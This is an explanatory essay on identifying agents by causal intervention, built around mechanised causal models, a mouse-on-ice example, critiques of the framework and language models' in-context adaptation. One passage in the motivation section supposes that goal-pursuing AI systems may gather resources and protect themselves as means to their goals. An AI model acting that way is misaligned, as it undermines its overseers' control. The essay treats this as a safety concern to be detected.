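# Testing for Agency by Intervention: Terminal Edges in Causal Graphs

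## What the test looks for, and the causal terms it needs

In economics, game theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is something that chooses its actions to bring about an outcome. A textbook identifies its agents, such as firms and buyers, and states their objectives. In a real system, it can be hard to tell whether a part is an agent, or which of its many effects it is acting for. Testing for agency by intervention is a proposal to answer both questions by experiment. The tester changes how the world responds to the part's output and checks whether the part's way of choosing changes too.

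*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the test and introduces it by comparing a rock with a firm. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and the firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. Judged by results alone, the two look alike, since the rock's size and the firm's price each suit some purpose very well. They differ in how they respond when circumstances change. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew it, the firm would probably charge a different price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and the water would run past it.

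Kenton and colleagues informally define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the information available at the time. The definition is conditional, so a firm in a market that never changes is still an agent if it would have set different prices in a different market.

"Optimiser" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means a part of a system whose choices respond to their consequences. A part whose output only happens to be good does not count. The informal definition also does not require success, so a firm that reacts to every shift in its market and still loses money is adapting.

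### Behaviour moved by reasons

Kenton and colleagues base the idea on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it picks an action because it expects the action to lead to something it wants.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how one might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. One could work from its physics, from its program, or from the assumption that it will make the best move open to it given its goals and information. Dennett calls this last approach the Intentional stance. He thought the best machines of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent had to assume they were rational. He also applies the stance to a mouse that can see a cat to its left and cheese to its right. Anyone would predict that it goes right, without knowing how mice behave in mazes.

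If the cat and the cheese are swapped, the same reasoning predicts that the mouse goes left. Kenton and colleagues turn that second prediction into an experiment, which Dennett did not require. For him, a system qualifies if ascribing beliefs and desires to it reliably predicts its behaviour. This is a generous standard. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) reports that the strategy works on clams, on apple trees and, for an electrician protecting a water pump, on lightning. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an alternative to Dennett's or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets him.

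None of this requires free will or a settled view on whether mice have beliefs. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), a later restatement by some of the same researchers, requires only that the choice could go one way or another and that the agent acts as if it had preferences. Its example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't turn it on.

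### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues give their own mouse example, which is simple enough to work out by hand. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go right (D = 1) or left (D = 0). The floor is icy, so its final position X (also 1 for right and 0 for left) equals D with probability p = 0.75; otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so U = X with probability q, and U = 1 − X otherwise.

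A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(U=1 \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gives (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.30. The value for right minus the value for left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here. Right is therefore better when p and q are both above or both below one half, and left is better when one is above and the other is below.

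| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

With the original numbers, a clockwork mouse that always heads right on the ice reaches the cheese in 70% of runs, exactly as often as a live mouse that has worked out the best choice. We can't tell the two apart just by watching them. If we move the cheese so that q = 0.1, the live mouse starts going left once it learns of the change. The clockwork mouse, like the rock, doesn't adapt, so it keeps heading right and its success rate falls to 30%.

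The change in p must be large enough to affect the mouse's choice. Zachary Kenton (2022), in a forum post also titled *Discovering Agents*, writes that the mouse will adapt if it knows that the ice has become more slippery. With these numbers, it will adapt only if p drops below one half, so that it slips more often than not. A tester who lowered p from 0.75 to 0.6 would see both mice keep going right and could conclude nothing from it.

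### Causal graphs and structural equations

The causal graph for this system is D → X → U. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain that an arrow from one variable to another means an experimenter could fix the other variables at some setting, change the first variable, and see the second respond. There is no arrow from D to U because the mouse's choice affects whether it eats only through its position. If an experimenter holds the mouse in the right-hand square, changing its choice doesn't affect whether it eats.

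The terms for such graphs come from family trees. D is a parent of X, X is a child of D, and U is a descendant of D.

A structural causal model, the formalism that Kenton and colleagues take from Judea Pearl, puts equations behind the arrows. D, X and U are its endogenous variables, meaning the ones whose values the model accounts for. All the randomness sits in a separate set of exogenous variables, which nobody observes and which have a probability distribution of their own. Write $\mathcal{E}^X$ for whether the mouse slips (1 with probability 0.25) and $\mathcal{E}^U$ for whether the cheese is on the right (1 with probability 0.9). The structural equations are then

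$$X = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } \mathcal{E}^X = 0 \\ 1-D & \text{if } \mathcal{E}^X = 1 \end{cases} \qquad U = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } \mathcal{E}^U = 1 \\ 1-X & \text{if } \mathcal{E}^U = 0 \end{cases}$$

The equations are deterministic, so the values of the ice, the cheese and the choice determine X and U. An arrow runs from one endogenous variable to another exactly when the second's equation depends on the value of the first.

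### Interventions

An intervention replaces an equation. A hard intervention, written do(X = 1) in Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for X with the constant 1. In the mouse example, someone picks up the mouse and puts it in the right-hand square, where it finds cheese with probability 0.9 regardless of what it had chosen.

The do-operator distinguishes intervening on a variable from observing it. An intervention can change only the variables downstream of it in the causal graph. Suppose a mouse chooses its direction by a coin toss. If we see it in the right-hand square (X = 1), we can infer that it probably chose right (D = 1), since P(D = 1 | X = 1) = 0.75. If we put it there ourselves, we learn nothing about its choice, so P(D = 1 | do(X = 1)) is still 0.5.

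A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation without fixing its value. For example, sanding the ice so that p rises to 0.95 leaves X dependent on D, but more strongly. Moving the cheese so that q falls to 0.1 is another soft intervention. The informal definition requires interventions like these because they change how the world responds to the mouse's choice but still let the mouse choose.

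It also matters whether the mouse can learn that the cheese has moved. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents settle on their policies from interventions made after. If someone moves the cheese for a single run without the mouse knowing, even a perfectly rational mouse goes right as usual. If the cheese stays mostly on the left for hundreds of runs, the mouse can learn to go left, so only the lasting change distinguishes it from the clockwork mouse.

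The cheese comes at the end of a run, so within that run it can't cause the mouse's choice at the beginning. But the cheese's general tendency to be on one side does influence the choice, through the mouse's rule for choosing. The graph D → X → U cannot represent this influence, so Kenton and colleagues add separate variables, called mechanism variables, for the rule, the iciness and the cheese distribution.

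### Decisions, utilities and game graphs

The live mouse and the clockwork mouse have the same graph, D → X → U, so the graph doesn't show which mouse chooses. A game graph adds this information by sorting the variables into types.

An agent sets the value of a decision variable, drawn as a square. A decision variable has no structural equation, so the agent chooses a decision rule, which takes what the agent can see at that point and returns a choice. The rule can include randomness. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its utility variables, drawn as diamonds. All other variables are chance variables, drawn as circles. In the mouse example, D is the decision variable, U is the utility variable and X is a chance variable. If there are several agents, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to each one.

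Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the example that Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use, Mr Jones checks whether it is raining before he decides about the sprinkler, so a dashed arrow runs from rain to sprinkler. In the mouse example, no arrow enters D because the mouse sets off without seeing where the cheese is. Its decision rule is just a direction, or a probability for each direction. Combining a rule with the equations for X and U gives an ordinary structural causal model again, from which one can compute the expected utility. For "always go right", the expected utility is 0.70.

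Such a model is usually called a causal influence diagram when it has only one agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines it as a causal Bayesian network with added decision nodes and utility nodes. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents.

### Why the labels needed a test

Researchers had been drawing conclusions from these labels for some time. In *Agent Incentives*, for instance, Everitt, Carey and colleagues start from a causal influence diagram and work out which changes in the environment would affect an optimal decision. Such an analysis depends on the diagram being accurate, but Kenton and colleagues objected that modellers often assumed the causal model without much justification, and that a mistake in it could lead to a wrong judgement about whether a system was safe. In *Discovering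 when an agent is present in a system*, DeepMind's 2022 announcement of the work, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues ask how anyone can know that a diagram accurately describes a training set-up.

They had machine learning in mind. They argue that a system that pursues a goal competently can be dangerous if it behaves pathologically in conditions its designers did not anticipate, or if it gathers resources and protects itself as a means to the goal. An analyst who overlooks the agent, or mistakes its goal, may miss this danger. An experimental test makes the labels falsifiable. Anyone who calls D a decision and U its utility predicts that the rule behind D will change if the cheese moves far enough and the mouse has time to learn of it.

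*Discovering Agents* has six authors: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of DeepMind; Sebastian Farquhar of Oxford, who began the work while at DeepMind; and Matt MacDermott of Imperial College London. They posted the first version on 17 August 2022 and revised it a week later, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. The claim in the abstract later became more careful. The 2022 abstract offers an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". In the abstract that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering agents*, reprinted for a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The first condition already applies to the mouse, because somebody, not the algorithm, had to choose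 D, X and U as the variables to measure.

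## Choosing the variables and separating their values from their mechanisms

The tester has to decide what to measure before running any experiment. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a conference tutorial, makes this the first step of the test and uses two sets of variables. Object-level variables take a value in each run, as D, X and U do for the mouse. Mechanism variables are the rules that produce those values.

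### A mechanism for every variable

Each object-level variable has its own mechanism, written as the same letter with a tilde. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ is the iciness and $\tilde{U}$ is the cheese's tendency to be on one side.

More exactly, the value of a mechanism is a full set of probabilities for its variable, given that variable's parents. X has one parent, D, so $\tilde{X}$ consists of two numbers: the chance of ending up on the right after choosing right, and the chance of ending up there after choosing left. On the original ice these are 0.75 and 0.25. $\tilde{U}$ is the chance of cheese in the right-hand square and in the left-hand square, 0.9 and 0.1. D has no parents, so $\tilde{D}$ is just the chance of choosing right. Once we know the three mechanisms, the probability of any run is a product:

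$$P(D, X, U \mid \tilde{D}, \tilde{X}, \tilde{U}) = P(D \mid \tilde{D})\; P(X \mid D, \tilde{X})\; P(U \mid X, \tilde{U})$$

If the mouse always chooses right, for instance, it keeps its footing and eats with probability 1 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mechanised structural causal model. Its endogenous variables split into two sets of equal size, object-level variables and mechanisms. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism among its parents, which specifies how the variable depends on its object-level parents. Arrows can run between object-level variables (D → X), from a mechanism to its own variable ($\tilde{X}$ → X), or between mechanisms, in which case they are called mechanism edges. The object-level arrows must not form a cycle, but the mechanism edges may.

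The live mouse and the clockwork mouse had the same graph as long as it showed only D, X and U. Their mechanism edges differ. If the live mouse always learns the best direction, its rule follows the equation

$$\tilde{D} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (2p-1)(2q-1) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } (2p-1)(2q-1) < 0 \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "always right" and 0 means "always left". The equation depends on both p and q, so there are mechanism edges from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. For the clockwork mouse, $\tilde{D}$ is 1 whatever p and q are, and there are no mechanism edges at all.

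The practice of giving each variable a separate node for its parameters predates this test. Kenton and colleagues credit the statistician Philip Dawid, who drew such nodes in 2002 and acknowledged that they might be linked, but did not study the links. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* added the links in what it calls mechanised games. In these games, the modeller already knows which variables are decisions and utilities, and mechanism edges run only into decision rules. Kenton and colleagues dropped the decision and utility labels, since the test is supposed to find them, and allowed an edge between any two mechanisms.

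This violates a common assumption in causal machine learning, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this assumption with altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. The live mouse's decision rule, unlike that law, changes when the ice does.

Cycles arise when two agents respond to each other. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses a job market example adapted from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university reduces it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm sees only whether the worker went to university. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Each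 agent's best decision rule depends on the other's rule, so there is a mechanism edge in each direction.

Equations that form a cycle can have several solutions, or none. The job market has several equilibria, in which the worker can expect a payoff of 5, 4 or 3.5. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* keeps them all and answers a causal question with a set of values. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that there is exactly one solution, before and after every intervention. This assumption is harmless for a lone mouse with a clear best direction, but in the job market the modeller would first have to specify which equilibrium the players reach.

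### Changes that last and changes that don't

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction between values and mechanisms by imagining that the mouse is put on the ice repeatedly and can adjust its rule based only on earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention applies in every round. An object-level intervention changes a value in a single round, after the mouse's learning has settled. In games, these are called pre-policy and post-policy interventions, respectively.

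The two call for different calculations. For a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then works out what the agents will do. For a post-policy intervention, one works out what the agents will do and then changes the game. Moving the cheese so that q = 0.1 gives these results:

| | Cheese moves in every round | Cheese moves in one round only |
|---|---|---|
| Live mouse | goes left, eats in 70% of rounds | goes right, 30% chance of eating |
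| Clockwork mouse | goes right, eats in 30% of rounds | goes right, 30% chance of eating |

Measuring a mechanism also takes many rounds, because the mouse's rule is how often it goes each way once it has stopped learning, and one round shows only a single choice. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many rounds. Estimating p to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 290.

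*Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes pre-policy from post-policy interventions by what the agents know when they choose, although the terms suggest a difference in timing. In an example from the tutorial by Carey and colleagues, a learning agent gets feedback from a helper agent that someone has modified to approve everything. The intervention is pre-policy if the learner knows about the modification and post-policy if it doesn't.

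In the job market this can make a large difference. Suppose someone secretly sends every worker to university, so the firm keeps its existing hiring rule. Studying lowers the workers' payoff by 1.5 on average, so they end up with 3.5 if the firm's rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if its rule is to reject them. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half the workers to university, whatever their temperament, and the firm knows this. The firm can then no longer infer a worker's temperament from a degree. It expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 by hiring a worker and to lose 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone, and the workers get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average.

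Both of these schemes treat an intervention as visible to everyone or to no one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent know about some interventions and not others. It also proves that any intervention breaks down into four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one.

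When a system may contain several agents, it matters which of them know about a change. Suppose the share of hard workers falls and only the workers know. The firm goes on hiring by its old rule, so a tester who thought the change was public would wrongly conclude that the firm doesn't adapt.

### How repeated rounds produce a mechanism edge

Ordinary forward causation can produce a mechanism edge like the one from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, even though that edge seems to run backwards in time because the mouse chooses before it eats. Kenton and colleagues show this in an appendix, using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. They call the arm X and the reward U, so X is the choice, as D is for the mouse.

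1. Draw two rounds, X¹ → U¹ and X² → U², and give each of the four variables its own mechanism.
2. Add the learning. The rule for the second round, $\tilde{X}^2$, depends on which arm the algorithm picked in the first round and what it received, so arrows run from X¹ and U¹ to $\tilde{X}^2$.
3. Marginalise the first round, which means dropping X¹ and U¹ from the graph while keeping any influence that passed through them. The path $\tilde{U}^1$ → U¹ → $\tilde{X}^2$ becomes a direct arrow, $\tilde{U}^1$ → $\tilde{X}^2$.
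4. Merge $\tilde{X}^1$ and $\tilde{X}^2$ into a single mechanism $\tilde{X}$, and merge $\tilde{U}^1$ and $\tilde{U}^2$ into $\tilde{U}$. To observe a merged mechanism is to observe it in the second round. To intervene on it is to set it in both rounds.

The arrows in step 2 run from object-level variables into a mechanism, which the definition of a mechanised model does not allow, so step 3 removes them. This leaves the object-level arrow X → U and a mechanism edge from the reward mechanism $\tilde{U}$ to the choice mechanism $\tilde{X}$.

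We can put numbers on this with the mouse. If we ignore its position, the mouse faces a bandit with two arms: right pays off with probability 0.70 and left with probability 0.30. Imagine a simple-minded mouse that tosses a coin in the first round. In the second round it repeats its direction if it found cheese and switches if it didn't. The chance that its second-round rule is "go right" is

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.30) = 0.70$$

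If the cheese moves in both rounds so that q = 0.1, right succeeds with probability 0.30 and left with 0.70, and the same sum gives 0.30. Someone who saw only the second round would find that changing the cheese mechanism had changed the mouse's rule. If the cheese moved only in the second round, the figure would stay at 0.70, because the mouse set its rule using the first round. An intervention on a merged mechanism therefore has to set it in both rounds.

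### Rules for choosing the variables

The derivation starts from variables that someone has already picked. Kenton and colleagues advise picking variables that describe something the modeller cares about, either because a possible agent could use it to influence the world or because it may be valuable in itself. For a system that recommends content, they suggest the content it selects and the user's preferences.

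It must also be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. If nobody can say what changing a variable would involve, its arrows have no definite meaning. The mouse's surroundings easily meet this requirement because the tester can set p by sanding the floor and q by deciding how often to put the cheese on each side. It is much harder to set how a user's preferences respond to content.

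The possible values of a variable should cover every outcome, and no two should be able to occur together. "Left" and "right" are enough for X only if the mouse always leaves the middle square. If it sometimes stays there, X needs a third value.

Finally, variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Suppose the tester added a variable L for whether the mouse is in the left-hand square. X = 1 would then rule out L = 1 by definition. To find an arrow, a tester changes one variable while holding the others fixed, and nobody can change X from left to right while holding L fixed.

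Kenton and colleagues also urge modellers to make clear which variables are mechanisms, because confusing them with object-level variables had already caused misunderstanding. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override. Their diagram showed the agent's policy as an object-level decision with an arrow into it from the override, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the redrawn version, the agent's decision rule responds to how overrides generally work, but the agent doesn't see the particular override when it chooses.

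These rules still allow several descriptions of the same system, some more detailed than others, and the choice between them can affect the test's result.

### Whether real systems divide this way

Ryan Carey, a co-author of both the tutorial and *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, doubts that this is a way to identify agents. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, he accepts that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with that division. To make it, he says, we would need to know what counts as a policy. We would also need to know which of the policy's causes count as representations of its influence on the world, because in reality an action can't alter the policy that produced it.

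Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He also asks how accurate any belief the ant has about the coming battle must be to count. He suspects that such questions have no objectively right answers. He grants that the definition brings some conceptual clarity, but thinks it mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

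Tom Everitt replied that the formalism does rely on the division. He pointed to the bandit derivation, which he thought the paper should have highlighted much more. In his view, the derivation gives a natural division to anyone who knows the object-level variables of a repeated game.

For a bandit algorithm this seems right. The programmer has defined the rounds, the arm and the reward, and the policy is whatever carries over from one round to the next and governs the choice. The derivation also answers part of Carey's worry about representations. The reward the algorithm received earlier connects the reward mechanism to the later choice, so the tester doesn't have to find a representation. The accuracy of a belief then matters only insofar as it affects whether the rule responds.

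But the reply depends on someone having already decided what a round is. Take the mouse that repeats a direction after finding cheese and switches after finding none. If we describe it one round at a time, its rule switches between "go right" and "go left", and the share of rounds in which the rule is "go right" falls from 70% to 30% when the cheese moves. If we describe it over its whole life, its rule is always "repeat what worked", wherever the cheese is. Only the first description shows adaptation, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer it. The programmer of a bandit algorithm has already decided what a round is, but nobody has decided this for an ant that fights one battle.

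Everitt replied that the reflex and the ant would both be different if they had evolved in a different world, so they reflect a decision by evolution. This treats each generation as a round, and it changes the question from whether the ant is an agent to which process has to do the adapting. On the accuracy of the ant's belief, he offered only what he called half-developed thoughts about "proper agents", which would be agentic in themselves and not merely because of the process that made them.

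Roman Leventov, another critic of the paper, argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through its object-level variable, then the modeller has made it up and could have chosen anything. He would place all three of the mouse's mechanisms in its brain, as things it has learned. The arrows should then run from the object-level variables to the mechanisms, since the mouse learns the mechanisms by observing what happens.

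The bandit derivation partly supports him. In step 2, arrows run from the first round's events into the second round's rule, as he wants, and they disappear only because step 3 drops the first round. But the iciness of the floor is outside the mouse's brain. If someone sands the floor overnight, the mouse slips less often the next morning, before it has learned anything. His objection fails for mechanisms like this one, which a tester can change directly.

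It holds for mechanisms that a tester can't change. Leventov's example is human preferences. People can report their preferences, which gives evidence separate from their behavior, but asking for a report doesn't change the preference. The bandit derivation doesn't help here because it assumes that someone can set the reward mechanism in both rounds. Kenton and colleagues' rule that it must be clear how to intervene on every mechanism would exclude such a variable. Leventov agrees with the rule, though he thinks it contradicts much of the rest of the paper.

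Leventov also objects that the repeated-play picture treats a policy as fixed for the length of a round. He calls this dangerous for agents that can reflect and plan their policies, including people, because they can abandon a policy after a single event. Other agents may know this and account for it in their own decisions.

Some of these cases fit the model because a decision rule can depend on what the agent sees. A mouse that sees the cheese on the left and goes left may just be following the rule "go where the cheese is". A modeller can represent this by adding an observation with an arrow into D. This works for events the modeller has foreseen and included, but not for a person who starts choosing in a new way after one bad experience.

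Everitt's reply doesn't cover that person, since the bandit derivation lets a policy change only between rounds. Shorter rounds would help only if the policy stayed fixed long enough to measure. The test should at least detect such a case. If changing a single event changes the policy, an experimenter with good enough measurements will find an arrow from an object-level variable into a mechanism. The algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use to draw the graph then stops with an error, because the graph is not a mechanised model, without determining whether the person is an agent.

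## Deciding which process has to adapt

After choosing the variables, the tester still has to decide which process gets the chance to adapt to an intervention. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the room falls below the target temperature, the thermostat still switches the heater on, so the room gets colder and the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built it to switch the heater on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

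A working thermostat reacts to the temperature by following a rule, such as "on below 20 °C", and the tester checks whether that rule changes. If the tester rewires the heater in a finished house, the rule stays the same, because only the thermostat is left to change it and it can't. The designers can set a different rule if the tester tells them about the heater before they start work.

### Design, training and evolution

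The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Developers often freeze the resulting policy, which means they stop updating its parameters. Kenton and colleagues say most such programs would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They conclude that the training process is an agent but the learned policy generally is not.

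A program trained to play the mouse on the original ice learns to go right. If we stop training it and then move the cheese, it keeps going right, like the clockwork mouse. If we train it again with the cheese in its new place, it learns to go left.

Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it is often necessary for detecting goal-directed behaviour. Two clockwork mice could be identical even if one maker chose the mouse's direction after studying the ice and the other tossed a coin. No experiment on the finished toys could distinguish them. Telling both makers about a change in advance could reveal the difference, because only the first would set a different direction in response.

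However, almost anything people make passes this wider test. A hammer would have a different shape if nails worked differently, and even the rock in the pipe passes if a plumber chose it for its size. In such cases the test mostly detects the designer. Leventov, commenting on the announcement by Kenton and colleagues, also objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems, so calling a system plus its creation process an agent will seem strange to them. He would prefer a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist".

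The spinal reflex, which Everitt traced to a decision by evolution, is a similar case. A person pulls their hand back from a hot surface before thinking about it. If pulling back began to do harm, the reflex would persist in everyone alive, and only later generations might lose it. Everitt compares it to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He calls a person a "proper agent" because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and he thinks an ant probably isn't quite one.

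A tester looking for a proper agent would make the change only after design, training or evolution had ended. When that happens is obvious for a thermostat, but less obvious for a trained program that can still take in information.

### Frozen policies that still adjust

A policy trained in a three-square world with no ice, where the cheese is always on the left, learns to go left every time. When someone moves the cheese to the right, the policy still goes left, so it seems correct to say that it isn't an agent.

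Now suppose the policy can see the squares. It also trains only with the cheese on the left, but happens to learn to move towards the cheese wherever it is. When someone moves the cheese to the right, the policy goes right without retraining. It looks much more like an agent, although its parameters are just as frozen.

The formal test still gives a negative result, because the policy's rule, "go where the cheese is", stays the same when the cheese moves. A tester could get a positive result by leaving the observation out of the graph, because the rule would then be just how often the policy goes right, which does change. But the cheese's position would then be an unobserved influence on both the choice and the meal, and Kenton and colleagues' game models require the unobserved influences on different variables to be independent.

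The policy's behavior on ice gives a better reason to accept the formal answer. The table compares the policy with the program that always goes right and with a mouse that sees the cheese and learns how the ice behaves.

| Chance of reaching the cheese | Original ice and cheese | Cheese moved (q = 0.1) | Ice reversed (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Goes towards the cheese it sees | 75% | 75% | 25% |
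| Sees the cheese and learns about the ice | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The policy that follows the cheese still works when the cheese moves. But it keeps heading straight for the cheese, and mostly misses, when the ice starts carrying it the wrong way three times out of four. So it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects, whereas an agent would.

A language model can be harder to classify. Suppose one with fixed parameters controls a character in a simulated world, and someone halves the gravity. The same take-off speed now carries the character twice as high, so reaching the same ledge requires a take-off speed about 29% lower. The character's first jumps overshoot. The model receives this result as input, reasons about the cause, and lowers the take-off speed. This is in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour using information in its input, without changing its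 parameters.

This time the policy does adapt to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues wrote only that a learned policy is "in general" not an agent, which leaves room for exceptions. But their reason was that the policy is frozen after training, and that reason fails here because the policy's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed.

The test's result depends on what the tester takes the model's decision rule to be. If the rule is the complete function from all the model's inputs so far to its next action, the parameters determine it, gravity has no effect on it, and the test detects no agent. If the rule is whatever the model currently uses to turn the height of a ledge into a take-off speed, in-context learning sets it, so it changes with gravity and the test can detect an agent.

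Using the current jumping rule seems more reasonable. It matches the repeated-play derivation, with each jump as a round and earlier jumps affecting the rule for later ones. We would also treat a person this way. The laws governing someone's neurons stay the same when gravity changes, but we don't conclude that the person can't adapt. The policy that follows the cheese still doesn't count as adapting under this choice, because what it sees in one run has no effect on the next.

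The language model is then an agent only while it keeps a record of its earlier jumps. If an operator clears its input after every jump, the model will make the same mistake each time, unless the operator tells it about the gravity. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human that their actions now have different consequences, and this can also work for a language model.

### Adaptation at different speeds

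In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues described adaptation as a matter of degree, using four levels from Dennett. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong at the Gregorian level, because people can teach them things in a prompt and because they learn a lot from humans during pre-training. Only learning from a prompt shows that the finished model can adapt. Learning during pre-training is evidence about the training process, so a tester who wants to know about the finished model should set it aside.

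They also suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by making mechanism interventions on different timescales, such as those of a human life or of evolution. The choice of timescale can matter even for a single mouse. Suppose a mouse has gone right 100 times on the original ice and found the cheese 70 times, and that it will turn left once fewer than half of all its tries have succeeded. The cheese then moves so that q = 0.1, and going right succeeds only 30% of the time. After n more rounds, its expected success rate is

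$$\frac{70 + 0.3n}{100 + n}$$

which drops below one half only when n is greater than 100. A tester who gives up after 50 rounds will think this is a clockwork mouse. One who waits for 150 will probably see it turn left. With 1,000 earlier rounds behind it, the mouse would need about 1,000 more. A verdict of "not an agent" therefore means little unless the tester says how long the system had to respond.

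The graph with separate mechanism variables leaves out this waiting because it describes the mouse only after its learning has settled. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, models the learning itself. It adds mechanism variables, including a policy that updates over time, to a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph that repeats the same variables at each time step and shows how one step influences the next. For a bandit algorithm, the new policy depends on the previous policy, the action taken and the reward received.

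None of these parts is an agent by itself. Ånestrand derives a "temporally abstracted" model from the model of the learning process. It describes how the system behaves once learning has converged, without referring to any particular time step. For the bandit, the policy in this model depends directly on how the rewards work, as it does in the graph that Kenton and colleagues obtained by merging two rounds. Agency "emerges" in the thesis in the sense that a system described step by step as a set of update rules can be described as pursuing reward once learning has converged.

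Some temporally abstracted models contain no agents, and a system may have more than one way to settle. Ånestrand's framework therefore describes potential outcomes, in which the agents and their environment have reached an equilibrium. This is more general than the test's assumption that there is exactly one solution, but the answer could then depend on where the learning started.

### What it takes to adapt without retraining

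The mouse that keeps score can adapt without understanding anything about ice or cheese. It would need to know more to respond correctly when told of a change, before trying anything. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

Their theorem covers an agent that makes one decision to maximise one known utility, under these conditions:

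- The decision affects the utility directly, and not by changing something else in the environment that the utility depends on. They call such a task unmediated.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent knows what has changed and responds without retraining.
- It responds well to every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, for instance by setting it to a constant or by swapping left and right. A mixture picks one such change at random, with known probabilities.

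In "almost all" environments, if the agent always responds in the best way, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything upstream of the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned. For example, a variable might affect how much the utility varies but never its average, so no choice depends on it.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Take the mouse off the ice, so that it always reaches the square it chooses, and let the cheese be on the right with probability q = 0.9. The tester announces that she will move the cheese to the left in a fraction m of rounds and leave it alone in the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, and a perfect mouse switches from right to left when this falls to one half, at m = 4/9. A tester who didn't know q could work it out from the switch:

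$$q = \frac{0.5}{1 - 4/9} = 0.9$$

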